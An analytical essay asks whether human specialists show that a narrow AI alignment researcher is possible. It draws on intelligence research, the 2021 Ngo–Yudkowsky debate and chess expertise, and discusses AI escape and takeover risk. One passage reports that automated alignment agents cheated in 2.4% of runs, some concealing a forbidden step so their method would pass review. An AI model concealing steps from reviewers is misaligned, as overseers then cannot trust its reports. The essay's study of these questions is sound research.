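# Human specialists as evidence about narrow AI researchers

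## What a human specialist can show about a narrow AI researcher

A narrow AI researcher is a hypothetical AI system that does research in one field about as well as a good human scientist and can do little else. People who work on the safety of advanced AI usually have alignment research in mind, the field that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A leading number theorist may know almost no chemistry, which seems to be evidence that skill at research can exist without much skill at anything else. But she also has general intelligence, a broad picture of how the world works and goals of her own, so it is unclear how far this evidence applies to a machine.

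### Alignment research and the wish for a narrow researcher

Much of the daily work in alignment research resembles the rest of computer science. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). It adds that the field contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers also disagree about how to define alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one definition, under which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Under that definition, alignment work is hard to distinguish from making AI more capable.

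The case for automating alignment research rests on speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) worries that AI systems will begin to accelerate the development of more powerful AI while the work of making it safe still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. He proposes as a milestone an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

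Such a system would be even more welcome if it could do nothing else, since a researcher that could not plan a cyberattack or manipulate its supervisors would do limited damage if its training had gone wrong. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI hoped that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would suffice, and expected them to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. The same post conceded that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that the abilities needed to automate alignment experiments overlap very heavily with those needed to automate research on more powerful AI. Even a narrow alignment researcher would therefore have an ability that many people would rather leave out.

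### Narrow in knowledge, in capacity, in motivation

A person is narrow in knowledge if she has trained in one field but could learn others. She is narrow in capacity if she could not become competent outside one field even with training. Narrowness in motivation is separate from both and concerns what she pursues. A mathematician, for example, may care about a single conjecture and almost nothing else.

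An expert who is helpless in another field shows only narrowness in knowledge. To show more, someone would have to train her properly in the other field and watch her fail, and few experts ever undergo that test. A professor of classics who never learned calculus may have lacked the ability, or she may have spent the years on Greek. She also speaks several languages, drives a car, keeps accounts and knows when a colleague is lying to her. None of this counts as expertise in a human being, though in a machine each item would count as a substantial capability. (Whether humans deserve the word "general" at all is itself in dispute, and the history of chess programs bears on it.)

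A specialist with narrow goals can still be very goal-directed, meaning that she chooses actions for the outcomes she expects from them. The mathematician with her one conjecture picks lemmas for their use in the proof, applies for grants, and avoids committee work. A machine that pursued one research result as persistently might also act outside its field to get it.

An AI researcher can also be a broad system assigned a narrow job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Each agent was given a small language model with a known fault, such as deception or flattery of the user, and had to find a training method that reduced the fault while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The assignment was very narrow, but the same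 agent could have written a sonnet or explained a contract. The narrow assignment also did not prevent cheating, which a monitoring process found in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases in which an agent concealed a forbidden step so that its method would pass review.

### General intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many unrelated fields. Psychologists study it by comparing people's scores on varied mental tests, such as vocabulary, memory for a story, copying patterns with blocks and matching symbols at speed. In a large group, people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and named the common factor behind the correlations *g*.

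The finding replicates well. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. All of them showed positive correlations and a general component, which accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. Warne and Burningham looked for samples where a general factor would be least likely to appear if it were only a Western trait, and still found one in 94 of 97 data sets from 31 countries.

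A simplified model shows how much unevenness this leaves. Put every score on a standard scale and write a person's score on test *i* as

*xᵢ* = *λᵢg* + *eᵢ*,

where *λᵢ* measures how strongly the test depends on *g* and *eᵢ* covers everything particular to that test, including luck on the day. Then *g* accounts for a share *λᵢ²* of the variance in test *i*, and tests *i* and *j* correlate at *λᵢλⱼ*. If *g* accounts for 40% of every test, any two tests correlate at 0.4. Someone three standard deviations above the mean on one test, roughly the best in 700, will on average be only 1.2 above the mean on another, and with normally distributed scores about one in ten such people will fall below average on it. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with very lopsided people.

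*g* captures only differences between people. If everybody had an ability to the same degree, factor analysis would not find it, because it would produce no variance and no correlations. Much of what people mean by general intelligence in discussions of AI is of this kind. Somebody who scores low on every test in the battery still learned a language in childhood and can find their way across an unfamiliar town. A low *g* score therefore does not mean that someone lacks general intelligence in the broad sense, so people with great skill and low *g* do not by themselves show that a machine could have the skill without that broader intelligence.

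No one knows what causes the correlations, either. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the usual interpretation, in which *g* is a real attribute that causes performance on the tests. The alternative is that *g* is a consequence of performance, a summary of scores that have no single cause. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows one way this could happen. In its model, cognitive processes help one another develop, which produces positive correlations among all of them without any underlying general process.

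If human abilities correlate because one process drives them all, a developer who wants strong research skill may have to build that process, and the other abilities may come with it. If they correlate because each one helped the others grow during childhood, a developer who trains only one might get only that one. But under this second explanation, reasoning that grows strong in people only with support from language and memory might need that support in a machine too.

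### Learning and competence

In everyday speech, "intelligence" can mean either the capacity to learn or competence, a distinction the engineer K. Eric Drexler draws in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). We consider a child intelligent because she can learn, though she is competent at very little, and an expert intelligent because she is competent, however well she learns new things. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still recognize her intelligence.

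Ordinary ageing produces a mild version of this separation. Deary and colleagues report that scores on tests of learned information, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, stay fairly stable on average from young adulthood into old age. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer, decline from young or middle adulthood onwards. An elderly specialist can therefore keep most of her knowledge but find new material harder than she used to.

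People cannot separate performing from learning, because they learn by doing and cannot switch the learning off. Drexler observes that separating them is standard practice in AI, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software that performs without changing. Developers can also pool what thousands of copies have encountered, and one system can acquire another's knowledge by download, whereas a human student needs instruction and study. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he places that ability in the whole apparatus that designs, trains and tests AI systems, so no single product needs to have it. On this picture, a general process could produce a narrow researcher, much as a university produces number theorists, except that the AI researcher would not keep learning after its release.

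Research is hard to do without continued learning, however, because so much of it consists of finding things out and then using them. Drexler's amnesic scientist would need somebody to keep notes for her. The agents that Chen and colleagues built have a similar limitation. Each round of work starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier rounds, so the agent reads a file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored, along with a leaderboard and a forum where parallel agents post their results. This works on problems with a numerical score. It is harder to say whether notes can replace learning in research that takes a year and whose question changes along the way.

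The analogy has a second gap. The amnesic scientist acquired her competence before her injury, while she could still learn. Her case shows that a person can use a skill after losing the ability to learn, but it does not show whether anyone could acquire the skill without that ability.

### Three claims about research skill

The hope for a narrow AI researcher contains three separate claims:

1. Research skill can exist without skill in other fields.
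2. Research skill can exist without general intelligence.
3. Research skill can exist without goal-directedness.

Human specialists establish the claim about other fields if it means only that a person can do excellent research in one subject while knowing little about the rest. If it means that the researcher could not acquire the other skills, it remains open. The claim about general intelligence goes further, since a system might be able to learn across fields but never have used that ability. The claim about goal-directedness does not depend on either of the others, since a system could have very broad understanding and pursue nothing, or pursue one thing relentlessly with hardly any understanding.

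All three claims concern what is possible, so one clear case would establish any of them. The case must be what neuropsychologists call a dissociation, in which one ability is present or spared while another is absent or lost.

### Why ordinary scientists are weak evidence

It is tempting to settle the claim about general intelligence by looking around a university. Every scientist there has general intelligence, so research presumably requires it. The inference fails, and Bayes' rule shows where. Take two hypotheses:

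- *Needs*: research requires general intelligence.
- *Inherits*: research does not require it, but every human being inherits it anyway.

Let *E* be the observation that all the scientists we know have general intelligence. The rule for updating is

P(*Needs* | *E*) / P(*Inherits* | *E*) = [P(*Needs*) / P(*Inherits*)] × [P(*E* | *Needs*) / P(*E* | *Inherits*)].

If *Needs* is true, people without general intelligence do not become scientists, so the probability of *E* is about 1. If *Inherits* is true, everyone has general intelligence, including scientists, so the probability of *E* is also about 1. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is therefore about 1, and a person who began at 50% for *Needs* stays at 50%. Observing more scientists does not help, because multiplying by 1 repeatedly changes nothing. Similarly, we cannot tell whether chemistry requires a sense of smell from the fact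 that nearly every chemist has one. Seeing whether a chemist who has lost her sense of smell goes on publishing would tell us.

The argument depends on general intelligence being almost universal among the people who might become scientists. Suppose that 2% of them lacked it, and that we loosened *Inherits* so that they entered science at the same rate as everyone else. The probability that a hundred scientists all had general intelligence would then be only about 13% under *Inherits* (0.98 to the power of 100), and the 50% would rise to 88%. But people pass through years of examinations before they enter science, and Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. Schools would screen out most people with low general ability whether or not research required it, which pushes the likelihood ratio back towards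 1. The high average test scores of scientists are weak evidence for the same reason.

Conversely, a brilliant physicist who is hopeless at everything else doesn't show that an AI researcher could be narrow. Such physicists would exist if human capacity were narrow, but also if it were broad, because life is short and twenty years spent on physics leave less time for other subjects. Similarly, the fact that every scientist has goals doesn't show that research requires them, since evolution and upbringing may give everyone goals anyway.

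Further progress has to come from cases in which general ability or motivation varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful search among people with severely limited general ability would find a genuine researcher with probability 1% if *Needs* is true, through some error in the testing, and 20% if the loosened *Inherits* is true. Finding one would lower a 50% belief in *Needs* to about 5%. Finding none would raise it only to about 55%, because the search would probably find no one in either case. The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the person's skill really is research, or something more limited that resembles it from outside.

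Machines that do the same work are the other source of evidence, but the successful ones so far are ambiguous in the same way as human specialists. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even at face value, the result is weak evidence for or against the claim about general intelligence, because Claude Opus 4.8 itself has a wide range of abilities. A machine that did the research but remained incompetent elsewhere, even after further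 training, would be more informative.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research on their own, and notes that automating AI development may not require them to. If the finding holds, the breadth of today's general models is not enough for open-ended research. However, the failure of a broad system cannot show whether such research requires breadth.

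## The 2021 exchange between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether an AI could be very good at science but not at much else. Ngo thought AI systems would probably become much better than humans at understanding the world, and at alignment research, before they became much better at seeking power. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected the first systems able to do that research to be dangerous in other ways too. They debated in a chat channel on 5 and 8 September, with Nate Soares of the same institute as moderator. In the published transcript, both use human scientists, and how humans became able to do science, as evidence.

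The topic grew out of a disagreement about strategy. Yudkowsky believed that whoever first builds a very capable AI must use it to stop others from building one that destroys the world. Ngo suggested using it to do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky considered this especially dangerous because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that the AI would be solving intellectual problems, which seemed less dangerous to him than bringing about outcomes in the world.

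Yudkowsky later asked people not to summarise the exchange by calling any one argument his main one, because his arguments depend on what the other person doubts.

### Brains that evolved for other purposes

Ngo observed that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science and far more to optimise them for seeking power, since our ancestors lived in harsh environments and in groups that rewarded it. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

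The idea is that a brain shaped for other tasks probably does science well below the limit of what is possible, so a machine could surpass it relatively easily. For example, evolution did not select people for multiplying ten-digit numbers, and machines surpassed us at arithmetic long before they could match us at walking over rough ground. Ngo pointed out that the difficulty can also be reversed, since a spinning wheel is trivial for an engineer to make but very hard for evolution to produce.

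Ngo made a similar argument about motivation. He suggested that humans pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution built deep into them, and that without these we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He placed mathematics nearer to pattern recognition than to running a company, which requires long-term memory, motivation, coherence over long periods and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. This seems right for a single step in a proof but less obviously right for a career in mathematics, since a hard theorem can take years of work, and keeping at it requires most of the same qualities.

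Ngo also argued from what he called the genomic bottleneck. A genome is too small to hold what the parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world afresh. Ngo thought that if children could have inherited more knowledge, individuals would have been much less capable at new tasks. Training a neural network imposes no such bottleneck, because the network keeps its weights from one step to the next. A network might therefore become good at a task while acquiring less general ability than a human needs for the same task. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck helps explain why humans generalise, and that humans developed in environments where they had to survive all day instead of solving mathematics problems.

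Ngo at first said that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things we evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky denied that this was the only reason, and Ngo accepted that it wasn't. Yudkowsky then said that removing five reasons something would go wrong does not help much if two harder ones remain.

### Handaxes, car design and red cars

In reply to the argument from mathematics, Yudkowsky said that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to chipped stone handaxes and to other people. He said that if Ngo knew what this reuse involves, Ngo would find it more plausible that skill at theorems would generalise to making handaxes and manipulating humans.

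On the second day he sketched how the reuse might have come about. Sexual selection on neatly chipped handaxes possibly drove early rises in intelligence. At some point outwitting other humans began to matter a great deal for survival and reproduction, which favoured people who could model other minds. They could also turn this ability on their own minds, and this reflection helped to make their intelligence general. All of this happened on the same savannah, with reproductive success as the only criterion. Selection never favoured people for building nuclear power stations, but the genes that helped with handaxes and scheming were enough to let humans build them.

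Yudkowsky hedged the early steps of this story, which are hard to check because nobody can rerun human evolution. The claim that mathematics still uses the same abilities is easier to check, and studies of mathematicians' brain activity provide relevant evidence.

Yudkowsky had made a simpler observation in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway, even though cars are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This shows that general-purpose equipment can produce an expert skill, but not that the skill needs all of that equipment. A car designer might rely on vision, spatial reasoning and planning and make little use of whatever lets her read faces.

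Yudkowsky also drew an analogy with driving cars of different colours. He argued that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not drive blue ones well after a few alterations. You can train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but you cannot easily keep it from having the ability, because the two tasks have almost everything in common.

This analogy explains Yudkowsky's position but gives little evidence for it. We know that a car's colour makes no difference to driving because we understand how driving works, but nobody understands research well enough to know whether proving theorems and manipulating people are as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones. Yudkowsky did give a reason to expect hidden overlap. He argued that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and that training will often find patterns that serve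 all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He suspected that the language models of the day would not find such patterns by growing larger, but said he could be wrong.

Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo's claim about Einstein was literally true in a broad sense, but he expected people to overestimate how much easier the science would be. A made-up example shows how they could both be right. Suppose science and conquest share a set of abilities that takes *S* units of effort to build. Science also needs special abilities that take *c* units, and conquest needs special abilities that take *p* units. The totals are *S* + *c* for science and *S* + *p* for conquest.

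- If *S* = 10, *c* = 2 and *p* = 90, science costs 12 and conquest costs 100. Developers could have an excellent scientist long before they had anything able to take over.
- If *S* = 90, *c* = 2 and *p* = 10, science costs 92 and conquest still costs 100. Science is the cheaper of the two, as Ngo says, but whoever has paid for it needs only 10 more for conquest.

Studying human specialists cannot show which set of numbers is closer to the truth, because everyone acquires *S* through birth and childhood, and a graduate student in mathematics adds only *c*. For the same reason, a finding that ten years of mathematics does not make a person more persuasive would not refute Yudkowsky. The closest human parallel to training an AI from nothing is evolution and childhood together, which nobody can repeat with mathematics as the only goal.

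GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Ngo counted this as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, though he thought it also favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for many specific fields. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and so a poor guide to systems with deeper understanding. In a later conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a rival view, which he associated with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

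More recent systems are also mixed evidence. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to repair faulty models run on a general-purpose model, so at least some of the first machines to do alignment experiments have been broad. Yudkowsky expected broad systems to come first. But developers train such models on text about nearly everything, which could by itself explain their breadth. A system that had trained only on research and proved good at something quite different would be better evidence for the comparison with red and blue cars.

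### Two opposite errors

Both men described a mistake that people make when they don't know how an ability works. Yudkowsky said that they imagine the ability is more separate from others than it is. For example, someone who doesn't know what proving theorems requires will make this mistake about theorem proving. He thought this bias was predictable and that Ngo could correct for it before learning the details.

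Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction. When we don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, he said, we tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about the visual and auditory cortices, or about eyes and ears, would in his view be much more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

His example also shows how people can correct the error. Some blind people have excellent hearing and some deaf people have excellent sight, so sight and hearing must be separable, and we could have learned this without examining the brain. No drivers can manage only red cars, which suggests that driving red cars is not a separate skill. To place research skill between these extremes, we need similar cases involving research, in which people have one ability but lack another.

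Each bias makes the person who has it too confident, and we cannot tell which is larger in this case just from knowing that both exist. Ngo therefore asked several times what the deep patterns behind research consist of. Yudkowsky said that he had never managed to explain them well. He compared the difficulty to that of physics students who can recite the law on polarised light but don't realise that it applies to sunlight reflected from water, and he thought that people would need exercises rather than explanations. He may well be right that the patterns are hard to teach, but a reader who does not already see the common structure has only the analogies to go on.

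### From theorems to experiments

Yudkowsky made his clearest concession about mathematics. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little. He imagined that a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, could save the world. Developers might then build a shallow system that learned a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself and combined them with a very deep search. The system would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He was unsure that this would work but thought it plausible.

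Ngo said he instead had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understood nothing else. The concession does not cover such a system.

Yudkowsky also thought that human mathematics involved more than pattern recognition, because people constantly pursue goals as they work, such as proving one result because they need it for another. A machine would need something to direct its search too. He suggested an outer framework like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Such a framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent in the worrying sense would plausibly be much easier to build. He also expected such a system to generalise to dangerous abilities more slowly than others, particularly if its designers avoided anything like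 the genomic bottleneck. He said that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics and no brighter than a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Empirical science adds several requirements. A computer can check a formal proof, but humans usually have to read and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so she needs some model of it. On many interpretations she must also think up experiments, which involves planning. Suppose a chemist suspects that either heat or light is spoiling a compound. She has to think of a test for which the two hypotheses predict different results, such as leaving a sample somewhere warm and dark. Choosing an experiment for this purpose is a small-scale form of goal-directedness.

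Ngo replied that all of this comes in degrees. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics. Particle collider results are also very different from what an animal sees and hears, and an AI could perhaps learn science from data more like the collider results without ever learning that it is an AI or that somebody is training it. Yudkowsky granted that a system that only analysed observations it had no part in causing would be more dangerous than a mathematician but maybe less dangerous than an active scientist. Few human scientists work purely this way, since even astronomers, who cannot experiment on stars, choose where to point their telescopes.

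They also disagreed about what it means to need only a little of an ability. Ngo argued that good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is which abilities a task requires at all. He said that making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

Long-term memory was Ngo's best example of a part that might be missing. He imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It would reason well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had not rewarded longer memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits were a sensible precaution but would not make the system safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, could attend to text about ten times as long as it was trained on. The agents of Chen and colleagues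 resemble Ngo's example, but they compensate for their lack of memory by reading notes, and a missing ability restrains a researcher only while nothing else can substitute for it.

On the second day Ngo separated the ability to plan from the wish to carry a plan out. He described a system that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and writes down the best plan, without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone gave it the actual state of the world as its imaginary situation, its plans would be just as powerful as those of a system with its own goals. People who can plan without wanting to act are common enough. A military historian can work out how a general should have won a battle without wanting to fight one herself, and a government could still hire her to plan one. Research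 skill may therefore exist without goals, as the third claim about a narrow researcher requires, and still be dangerous when someone else uses it.

### Claims that people could settle

Much of the argument concerns what a training process will find first, and no study of humans can answer that. Yudkowsky stressed that he was talking about defaults. He thought someone with enough knowledge could build a system that drove only red cars, but that the first methods we discover would not produce one. Other claims in the dialogue are about people or imply something about them.

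Parts of the exchange concern motivation and breadth among very able people. Yudkowsky cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to develop the theory of utility functions and had opinions on politics. Yudkowsky said that von Neumann's achievements did not come from a "very specialized hypernerd" who spent all his intelligence on mathematics, science and engineering. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who commented on the transcript, suggested that sex differences in power-seeking might be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning.

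| Claim | Who made it | Evidence from people that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics reuses the reasoning behind toolmaking and dealing with other people | Yudkowsky | Mathematicians who lose those abilities and keep their mathematics |
| Evolved emotions and rewards drive human goals, and intellect would largely survive without them | Ngo | Patients who lose their drive and their ability to solve problems together, from an injury that affects only drive |
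| Mathematics depends less than running a company on long-term memory, motivation and self-monitoring | Ngo | Mathematicians who suffer as much as managers when these fail |
| The greatest scientists are not narrow | Yudkowsky | Scientists of the first rank who understand almost nothing else, in spite of trying |
| Among the very able, reasoning matters more than temperament in producing large ambitions | Yudkowsky | Equally able people whose ambitions differ mainly with temperament |

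Von Neumann, like any other scientist with broad abilities, is weak evidence. A single scientist who was truly narrow in capacity would be much stronger evidence. But one such exception would not force Yudkowsky to abandon his position, because he was describing a tendency that begins near the top of the human range.

Tests of drive are more promising, because some patients lose much of their motivation while still scoring high on intelligence tests. Even a clear result would only partly support Ngo, because these patients, like Drexler's amnesic scientist, acquired their abilities before the injury.

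Ngo also pointed out that people raised in different cultures and centuries vary widely in their goals, their styles of reasoning and the moral rules they will not break. If people with roughly the same brains can differ so much, he argued, training might make an early AI very unlike a relentless planner. Yudkowsky replied that humans are broken in ways that may be peculiar to humans, so nobody should count on the same oddities appearing in AI. This objection applies equally to the human evidence that supports his own side, such as handaxes and car design.

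### General intelligence as a threshold

Some people who share Yudkowsky's expectations have since gone further and described general intelligence as a property that a mind either has or lacks. They compare it to the way a computing system that meets a certain minimum can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, while a system just short of the minimum cannot. On this view, nearly all humans are past the threshold, and Einstein differs from everybody else in resources such as working memory. They cite as evidence that humans can understand the behaviour of every animal we study, while no animal understands ours.

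If the view is correct, every human specialist is narrow only in knowledge. A machine that could open up a new field of mathematics would also be past the threshold, and so would have what it needs to learn deception. The same would be true of any machine useful as a researcher, because one that could not open up a new field would be of little use.

Human evidence cannot support so strong a conclusion, since hardly any people lack general intelligence. The analogy with computers also creates a problem for those who use it, because even extremely simple systems meet the threshold for computers. If minds are similar, today's AI systems may have passed the threshold some time ago without anything dramatic happening. Critics add that skills such as chess and the use of language once seemed to require general intelligence, and that engineers have repeatedly produced them without it.

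Another difficulty for the view is that nearly all humans are generally intelligent, yet none can take over the world alone. A machine might likewise cross the threshold of general intelligence at or below the human level, which would give researchers time to study it. The usual answer is that a human brain cannot enlarge itself, whereas developers can keep enlarging an AI and may not notice when it becomes general.

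One proposed test is to train an AI on data that excludes an entire scientific field, then give it the problems that led people to create that field. Success would be impressive, but failure would show little because very few humans could pass.

### Later arguments about research

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, then at the same institute as Yudkowsky, tried to derive the conclusion from the nature of the work instead of from human history in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They considered research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They called such tasks hard, meaning that only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeeds, people can specify success only by its outcome, and the obstacles are new and varied.

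They argue that an AI could not store a solution to every obstacle in advance, because there are too many and some have never occurred before. It is more efficient to keep the desired outcome in view and work out a response to each obstacle as it appears. An AI that does this reliably will behave as though it were pursuing the outcome. They make the idea precise with a measure of shared information. Let *a* be the early actions, *s* the later state of the world and *g* whether the AI has achieved its goal. The goal concerns outcomes if

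*MI*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*,

where *MI* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, and *ε* is a small number. In words, once you know how things turned out, learning which actions led there tells you almost nothing more about success. A cure for cancer is a cure however the researchers found it. A rule such as "always act kindly" is different, since you have to look at the actions themselves.

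Human researchers fit this description fairly well. Barnett and Gillen note that people often give up before reaching their goals but have still pursued them well enough to reshape the world. They also argue that such research requires an AI to learn facts and skills that nobody taught it, as Manhattan Project scientists did when they invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to solve problems too complicated to calculate directly. An AI that succeeded at this research would therefore be unlikely to remain narrow in knowledge.

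The Manhattan Project also supports the other side. It needed metallurgists, chemists, explosives experts and administrators, and no one person had all their skills. But Barnett and Gillen are thinking of an AI that makes research thirty times faster, and so does about 97% of the work, including coordination. Much of their argument would not apply to a narrow system that did a tenth of the work under human direction. They accept that AIs that write fairly simple code can be both useful and safe, but they think these AIs could not speed up research dramatically, because they cannot design novel experiments or build new theories from data.

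They count alignment research among the hard tasks because they expect it to require new mathematics, experiments to test the theory, and very large software projects. They do not defend this prediction at length, and their wider argument does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the red and blue cars in 2025. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss a proposal to use a highly persuasive AI to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. Although such a system would only have to talk, persuading people who know its reputation and are on their guard would require it to predict their reactions in detail, and the abilities that let it do so would also be useful for other problems.

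They raise a different objection to an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs. They ask which theorem would prevent somebody else from building a dangerous AI, rather than arguing that the proof-writing AI would itself be dangerous. They report that nobody has given them a good answer. Anyone who could translate the English sentence "I am safe to use" into precise mathematics would already know most of what they needed to build a safe system.

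The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also compares ChatGPT with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. Only ChatGPT led people to expect great economic change, which Yudkowsky and Soares connect with its generality. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people ever wanted to pay for chess moves. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is narrow, yet it solved a problem that scientists cared about a great deal. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky observed that it did this while well below a human level of general intelligence. He maintained that designing tiny machines out of proteins would be a different kind of problem. If it were not, he said, a successor to AlphaFold could do it and be just as safe.

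### Capable enough to help, too weak to rebel

The hope for a narrow alignment researcher may also fail because the AI has to be good enough to solve alignment but not good enough to escape human control or build a successor that could. Sceptics doubt that any AI fits this description. They argue that a system better than the best human experts at AI research and philosophy could combine those abilities with great speed and huge numbers of copies. Because it would spend its time studying the motives of AI systems, it would also be unlikely to overlook its own. If a safe range of ability exists, they expect that it is small and that companies competing to build more capable systems would go straight past it.

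One reply is that the AI does not have to solve the whole problem. Weaker systems could do much useful work while humans kept them under control. This work could help people align somewhat more capable systems, which would then take over more of the research. Another reply is that an AI could be slightly better than the top experts in the relevant fields without being vastly superhuman in everything else. Both replies are weaker if alignment requires a few discoveries of genius, because a lot of ordinary work might not produce them.

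Human alignment researchers fall within the disputed range, since they make progress and none of them could overpower the rest of humanity. Their work shows that partial progress does not require dangerous ability, but they have not solved the problem, and solving it might. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he could think of nothing a person barely smarter than today's humans could do that would be enough, except to build a safe AI. A human researcher is also only one person working at human speed, while a company could run thousands of copies of an AI with her abilities. Skills that are harmless in her might be dangerous in all those copies together.

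## Chess masters and the programs that beat them

Chess is useful evidence because people and machines have both mastered it, in very different ways. Psychologists have studied chess players for about a century, and engineers have built programs that play far better than any human. Before those programs existed, every strong chess player was a person with general intelligence.

### What a master has learned

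The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. He found that masters considered about as many moves and searched about as deeply, but were much better at picking the right moves to consider. Masters could also rebuild a position from memory almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, while players below master level did much worse.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory experiment with a master, a strong amateur (class A in the American system) and a beginner. They took positions from published games, let each player look for five seconds and counted the pieces he put back on the right squares. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master lost his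 advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

The master's memory was therefore not unusually good in general. Chase and Simon thought he had learned to see groups of related pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a player who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five.

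Chase and Simon tried to find the groups of pieces by timing the players' hands. When a player copied a position that stayed in view, he usually placed the pieces from a single glance within two seconds of one another, and paused longer when he had to look again. The gaps were similar when he rebuilt a position from memory, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new group. The groups did not depend on remembering particular games. The master recognised four of nine positions from a book of puzzles, but he recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the rest.

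Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks went on to report that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master recalled about two pieces and the beginner about three. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect the difference on their own.

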